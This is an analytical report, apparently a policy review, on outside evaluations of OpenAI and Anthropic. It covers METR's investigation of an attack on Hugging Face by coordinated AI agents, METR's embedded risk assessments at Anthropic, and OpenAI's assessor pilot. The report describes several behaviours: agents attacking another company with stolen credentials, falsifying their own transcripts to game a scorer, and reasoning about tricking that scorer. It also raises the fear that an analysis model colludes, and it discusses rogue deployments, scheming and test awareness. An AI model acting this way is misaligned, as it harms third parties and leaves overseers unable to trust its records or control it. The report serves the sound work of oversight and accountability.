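| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
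| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The proposal allowed for narrower first investigations that could give the public basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. Nobody has announced a fuller investigation with the access METR described.

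### How the records changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries from the board. The entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

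On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to proceed without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full data would take substantially longer to assemble. It also invited them back for two days to ask how it had compiled the records they already had.

OpenAI had chosen those 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a reasonable way to start tracing an intrusion. It works much less well for learning how agents organised themselves, because it can miss an agent that spent its time assigning work or studying the scorer.

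During the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, even though it had picked them for their connection to the attack. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since it confirmed the gap and offered a third visit with better data.

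For that visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the selection included every run of ExploitGym by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. Nobody had to judge which runs were important, and anyone who knows the rule can work out what it would miss, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

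After the second visit, the investigators knew what kinds of messages the agents sent but were very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On the third, new records let them match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and they pieced together large joint projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. Some agents handed out assignments, and others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the group information. The investigators also learned that PHASEONE, which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

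The investigators also discovered late that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had kept the investigation to two days, the public would probably have read a tentative account of the attack, with no warning that some of the underlying records were false.

Even on the third visit, the investigators could not look through OpenAI's data systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI's staff provided them. The storage area that held the board also contained about 18.8 million other entries, which the investigators could examine only with the help of an OpenAI researcher.

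The investigators found an easy way to check at least one part of the data. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all with the time and computing available. The investigators estimated the times from clues in the text, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. A developer that can't supply a whole dataset can often supply a small random sample, which is enough to test an estimate.

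### What 100 messages can prove

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the tracing exercise to check how complete the new set of transcripts was. They randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, that had been sent on the board between 7 and 13 July, and had AI agents search every transcript for the action that posted each one. If the set is complete, it should contain that action for every message.

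If a share *p* of all messages came from agents missing from the transcripts, the chance of finding none of those messages in a random sample of 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 37% when *p* is 1%, so finding none would be weak evidence against a gap of that size. It is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so finding none would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the missing share was below about 3%.

The real sample had one miss. The investigators found both the author and the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author for six more, and could not place the last. The same kind of calculation gives these limits:

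| Messages without a match, out of 100 | What it would mean | Upper limit on the missing share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every author found (hypothetical) | About 3% |
| 1 | One author not found | About 4.7% |
| 7 | Seven posting actions not found | About 13% |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, though the sample alone guarantees only a little over 95%. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity. Many transcripts were missing pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes restarted and wiped recent work. A separate method put the loss from restarts at 3 to 4%.

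These percentages describe messages on one board. An agent that only read the board could not be sampled, and one that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to be sampled as one that wrote a single message. Agents also shared files through outside services and Hugging Face. The sample did not cover those channels, though the investigators' searches suggested that they carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

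OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing the two is a good way to catch accidental omissions from the transcripts, as the second visit showed, but it would not reveal a case where a company had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI did this. An investigator with direct access to the original systems would be better able to rule it out.

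### Records the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), an agent had falsified entries to show a command or result different from the real one. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but they altered the same records the investigators later read.

Tracing messages could not have revealed this. A match shows only that a transcript exists and contains the message, so a transcript with false entries elsewhere would also pass. Tracing 10,000 messages would put a much tighter limit on how many records could be missing, but it would not test whether the remaining records are true.

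The investigators found the false entries by having GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for tampering. The cases it found were small, obvious tests. It missed others, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message board, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators doubted that they had missed anything much worse. They argued that if agents had tampered without leaving a trace, they would have expected to find some cases between that and the crude tests. This argument is reasonable if the search could recognise such cases, but the search had already missed simpler ones.

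OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. That attestation would still be true if the agents had altered the transcripts before OpenAI handed them over. A firmer check would compare the transcripts with a record the agents could not access, such as logs kept on separate machines. Investigators who can only request data must know that such a record exists before they can ask for it.

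### A model that took part in the attack

There were about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at a normal pace would need about 250 hours to read one of five million tokens, or very roughly 3.75 million words. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from the third visit were its own.

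Wijk and colleagues gave three reasons to distrust what the analysis agents told them, one of which was that the agents made errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the messages made little sense without their context and the agents' reports were hard to follow, so they often had to defer to the agents.

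Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, that agent suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

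The third reason was that Sol might deliberately mislead them. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about the cooperation might make it more likely to collude. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Asking the same model for a second opinion does little to fix these problems. A model from another company would at least have different biases, but the investigators do not explain whether they could have used one. They could also have planted invented examples of misconduct among the transcripts and counted how many Sol reported. This would have measured Sol's errors and some of its bias, though a model that recognised the planted examples could report those and still hide real ones.

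The problem is worst for the reassuring findings. When Sol found an agent reasoning about how to trick the scorer, a person could read the passage and judge it. But the investigators' finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends on Sol having recognised such reasoning wherever it occurred. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts and had too little time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including one on evading security checks.

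They nevertheless thought that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the same time without AI. They believed a careful person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but nobody had the time. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) calls it a paradox that investigators may have to rely more on AI as it becomes more powerful.

### Free credits as a dependence

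Under its standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. AVERI, the auditing institute headed by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has a similar policy. MINT Research reports that it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

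There are good reasons to treat cash and credits differently. An evaluator can't pay salaries or rent with credits, so it is less likely to depend on them to survive. Credits also cost the developer less than their list price, since it already owns or rents the computers. But the investigation at OpenAI could not have gone ahead in a similar form without them. Unlike cash, credits can also be spent only on the donor's models.

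OpenAI controlled the speed of the work as well as its price. On the first visit the investigators could process 40 million tokens a minute. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one reading of the whole set would take about two hours and forty minutes at the first limit and sixteen minutes at the last. Twelve readings at the first limit would take more than 32 hours, most of a two-day visit, no matter how many credits the investigators had. At the last limit they would take a little over three hours.

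Sol's filters against hacking requests also interfered with the investigators' analysis of the attack until OpenAI gave them access to the model without those filters. The investigators called this access crucial.

Brundage has suggested funding audits in general through a pool that the whole industry pays into, or through a rule that the audited company pays but does not choose its auditor. A pool could have covered the $400,000, a large sum for a nonprofit. An investigator would need a separate right to a higher token limit and to have filters switched off, because neither funding arrangement would have secured these.

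### Invitation or legal power

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

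Critics thought the arrangement too weak to count as independent. They objected that the team was tiny, that the scope was narrow, and that investigators who need a company's goodwill to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Some called for a body with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. Accountants would recognise this as a self-interest threat, although the motive was partly public-spirited, because the public also loses if companies stop inviting outsiders. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted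 transcripts, making busy staff available and inviting them back twice. In a statement quoted by Forlini, METR said this "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents."

The findings are evidence of the investigators' honesty. The investigators reported that 700 agents attacked another company and that records inside OpenAI were falsified, and they described the weaknesses of their own evidence at length. The investigation is less convincing as a precedent, because OpenAI was generous in August 2026, when the attack was already public and drawing wide attention. The next developer may have an incident that no outsider knows about, and can decide whether to invite investigators. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, but those are also voluntary.

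The air-crash comparison holds up fairly well on dependence, because the safety board also relies on manufacturers' engineers, who know the aircraft best. But the board can open an investigation without an invitation, decide its scope and subpoena records, and its own staff write the analysis. With those powers, the investigators at OpenAI could have included the training run and the week after 13 July, without worrying about being invited back.

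Employees may speak less freely under compulsion when lawyers expect a lawsuit. US law reduces this problem for air crashes by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about cause out of suits for damages. AI companies have no such protection, and the nine researchers who talked to METR might have been more guarded with an official who could use their words in court.

On 20 August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, demanding records by 14 September about the main model, the safeguards, internal complaints and other incidents of unauthorised access. The demands, as listed by MINT Research, include much that OpenAI had kept from METR. If OpenAI hands over the transcripts, the attorney general's office will have to find its own experts to interpret them, and those experts will need a model to do most of the reading.

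## METR's team inside Anthropic

OpenAI called METR in after an attack. Anthropic has used METR more regularly, mostly to review its risk reports, in which the company argues that the dangers from its models are low. In about a year, METR went from commenting on papers Anthropic sent it to spending eleven weeks inside the company. That gave it a view of Anthropic's research that few outsiders have had, but it could publish less than half of the evidence it found most informative.

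### Reviews that relied on Anthropic's answers

In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It judged the risk very low. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 might be capable of some misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss.

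METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and sample data from earlier tests, and it interviewed staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. It then followed up on some of the answers, asking among other things how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. If the answer about whistleblowing were wrong, an evaluator that can only ask would have almost no way to find out. Readers know even less, because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

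An earlier version of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version raises 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic fixed many of the problems in its own report. A good review should lead to such fixes. But the numbers would also fall if a company talked its reviewer out of valid objections, and readers who see only the final version can't tell which happened. A published list of the resolved issues would help them judge.

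Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. These were fairly small and mostly concerned training methods, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance. But METR recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4, and Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

The next arrangement, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

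The companies could not approve or block the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But a company could leave the pilot for any reason, with no public announcement, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's private findings, the public would not know. The companies could also redact their own non-public information. METR disclosed redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without disclosure.

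METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That rule is sensible if METR applies it to flattering claims too, but METR mentions only unflattering ones.

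That spring, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

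### The terms announced in October

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

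Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, but that a trusted evaluator can read the material and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic also says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The arrangement would solve much of the problem METR had in 2025, when it had to ask for each piece of evidence, because someone who can search internal systems can find a problem that nobody thought to mention.

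The company equipment makes METR more dependent on Anthropic. A firm that owns a laptop and runs the network can usually record what the user opens, so Anthropic could in principle see which lines of inquiry METR was following before METR raised them. But there is a good security reason for the equipment. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but a developer would still have reason to keep its training data on its own machines.

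### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. This speedup matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix the dangers of each new model. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes thresholds for the speedup.

METR worked on the longer document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that this took about two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 working weeks in total. By comparison, the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent less than four working weeks in total on OpenAI's premises. At Anthropic, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal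 data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and since October 2025. The last column below converts each estimate into months of progress at the old rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Earlier progress now made in a year |
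|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times | About 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | About 17 months |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

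That conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. AP (2026) reported the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Benchmarks provide much less evidence about work such as choosing a research direction, so progress there may have accelerated less.

The measurement depended on scores from unreleased models, which only Anthropic could supply and which remote testing of released products could not have revealed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models' scores make that reading much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

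METR tested at least one unreleased model itself. In September it had API access to an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, listed in the assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on its strong result on a task about training a small language model quickly, and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Direct testing is a useful check on the company's figures, though METR could not retest every model in the trend.

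METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and stressed that it was very unsure of this. As a rough calculation, if research is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is making research less than twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Without AI's contribution to the increase, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67. If research is now three times as fast, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.14. Both results are probably a little low, because the calculation ignores the help AI was already giving before October 2025. METR's range therefore includes values on both sides of a doubling, which mattered for its second document.

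### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this claim and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software.

METR received a private version with more detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

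METR was right about the wording. Anthropic's public statement agreed with its best estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was fairly confident the figure was below two, when privately it considered a higher one plausible.

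The difference affected METR's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be correct because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. From her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked to her as though Anthropic had already passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

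The public learned of the private wording because METR had read both versions and could write about them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review and evidently let this comparison stand, even though it made the August report look less candid. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means readers learned about the discrepancy with Anthropic's permission.

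### The missing evidence

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The safety reason for the redactions is serious. METR had seen training compute by type of work, measurements from inside the training process and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could use such data to decide where to spend its own money, and a safety assessment that helped everyone build powerful models faster would partly defeat its purpose. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives. The safety reason also justifies withholding a lot in this case, because much of the best evidence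 about why a company is progressing quickly would help others do the same.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published benchmark trend was METR's whole case. METR also published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, but METR says the table or notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

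The table is more useful than a general notice because it shows which kinds of evidence are missing. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. METR publicly concluded that it had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration. A reader who knows the analysis is missing can see that this conclusion rests mostly on METR's word, while the 1.9 estimate comes with some published data.

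Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. A second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, because readers could more safely trust METR's account of data that clearly pointed one way.

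Some weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, why she was uneasy about relying on private judgement. Financial auditors can apply settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argued that the field cannot develop such standards while the evidence stays hidden, because other researchers have nothing to examine and correct. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of data that only Anthropic and a few METR staff have seen.

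Under the confidentiality policy METR published in February 2026, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and METR keeps sensitive projects separate from its other staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves even fewer colleagues who can challenge the team's interpretation. Showing the full version to someone with legal authority would be one way to get a second reading without publishing anything. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

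### Which agreement applied

Anthropic announced the new terms nine weeks into METR's eleven-week assessment, so the assessment must have begun under an earlier agreement. METR's publications that autumn also differ in the rights they describe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they started before the announcement, did not have the access it described and expected different terms in future. METR published its summary of the Claude Mythos 5.2 tests under yet another agreement, which was unpaid and let Anthropic edit the text.

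| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Terms announced on 15 October | Near-employee access for six people | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
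| Claude Mythos 5.2 summary, 9 November | API access and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

METR's access for the November assessment resembles the October arrangement, but the November terms allowed redaction of any non-public information, while the October arrangement allowed only narrow redactions. The most likely explanation is that METR received the new kind of access early, while an older or transitional agreement governed what it could publish. However, METR's right to disclose the redactions matches principles it published on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, so METR and Anthropic may have updated part of the agreement.

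If the October terms did apply, "narrow" redactions can cover most of the key evidence, and Anthropic promised less in the announcement than it seemed to. If they did not, nobody has yet seen how Anthropic uses its new right to redact. The first assessment conducted entirely under the October terms will be a better test.

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of independence by itself. Anthropic had its strongest rights over the misalignment review, including a veto, but removed nothing. That review was short and drew on a single document. Anthropic had weaker rights over the November assessment but used them heavily, because METR had seen much more sensitive material. When an evaluator has deeper access, the developer usually has more to redact, so a report without redactions may only mean that the evaluator didn't see much.

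### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because its staff are too few and too close to Anthropic's, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic by that standard.

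METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers allow for a tie, but it doesn't remove the tie, and readers can't know how much to allow for it. METR therefore has a problem with independence in appearance. Like AISI, it would struggle to find qualified people without such ties, but it could keep the people with the closest ties to Anthropic off the Anthropic team.

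METR is more independent financially. It is funded by donations and accepts none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, and losing its relationship with Anthropic would not bankrupt it. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators rule out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion, but the operational one is harder to meet because METR used Anthropic's equipment, offices and systems, as well as free tokens to analyse the data. METR could survive without these resources, but it could not have carried out this assessment.

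Whether Gyges is right about staffing depends on what the evaluators are asked to do. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people produced a substantial answer to one question in eleven weeks. Amodei had described a much larger role, in which embedded evaluators would check that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Six people cannot do all of that continuously at a company whose models and research change every few weeks. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who also work with other developers. With $71 million METR can hire more, but it would be recruiting from the small community that Gyges worries about.

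METR's published record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a central conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave it far more access, when one would expect less if the company punished criticism. In November METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold and that its public wording could have been more informative. Gyges wrote that presenting METR as a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. The November documents make that reading less plausible, since they gave Anthropic's critics new material.

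However, none of these findings required Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. METR agreed in both October 2025 and November 2026 that the risk was low. Nobody knows how either organisation would behave if, a week before a launch, METR concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. METR's ability to publish its conclusion without Anthropic's agreement would matter a great deal then.

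Gyges's objection about authority still applies under the October terms, because METR remains at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not name METR, so the company could replace METR with a more accommodating evaluator without breaking it. For now, METR's main protection is that ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic.

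## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

After Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September 2026. OpenAI announced its first programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations and much narrower terms. Less than three weeks later, one of the four, Apollo Research, complained publicly that OpenAI had made Apollo's assignment much narrower than the announcement described.

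### Why Apollo wanted to examine training

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. The attack's timing supports this, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model and a test just before release would have come too late.

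Apollo also pointed out that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, where it might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor's training. Other risks depend as much on the model as on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to an alarm. A finished model may recognise that it is being tested, which earlier checkpoints can be less likely to do, as the sharp rise in test awareness during o3's training suggests.

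Apollo specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it concentrated on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to defeat the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer can safely continue building frontier models only if it can confidently make four claims:

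1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. The model has never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, internal records that show no subversion are much weaker evidence that it never tried.

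OpenAI adopted these claims almost unchanged as the subject of Apollo's assessment. Apollo therefore had a large say in the questions, but OpenAI controlled the evidence needed to answer them. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

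### The dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from staff. In August, the investigators at OpenAI needed employees to explain the records and confirm that the first set was incomplete. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a later statement in which OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

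The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents.

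Wang had access to an executive's email account for recruiting and asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot check either side's account, but the two sides may agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. OpenAI could see a breach of trust in the same conversations that Korbak and Balesni thought were part of their jobs. The letter makes a similar point in its complaint that OpenAI treated conduct as normal one month and as grounds for dismissal the next.

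Evaluators have a problem whichever account is right, because an employee who has just seen METR's contact lose his job has a reason to answer only the question asked and volunteer nothing. If OpenAI is right, its staff need to know exactly what they may tell an outsider, and if the researchers are right, following the usual practice did not protect them. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and although they have an interest in saying so, the dismissals very likely had some such effect.

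Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, went further and treated the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. The dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, which remain in dispute. Nolan's narrower point is easier to support, because an invited evaluator depends on staff whom the company can dismiss and the evaluator cannot protect.

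The letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. It also warned against using the dismissals as a reason to end the work with METR or greatly reduce auditors' access. OpenAI kept METR, and its November programme included rules for conversations with employees.

### What each assessor examines

The assessors' subjects overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's description of the work.

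| Assessor | Subject | Planned access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
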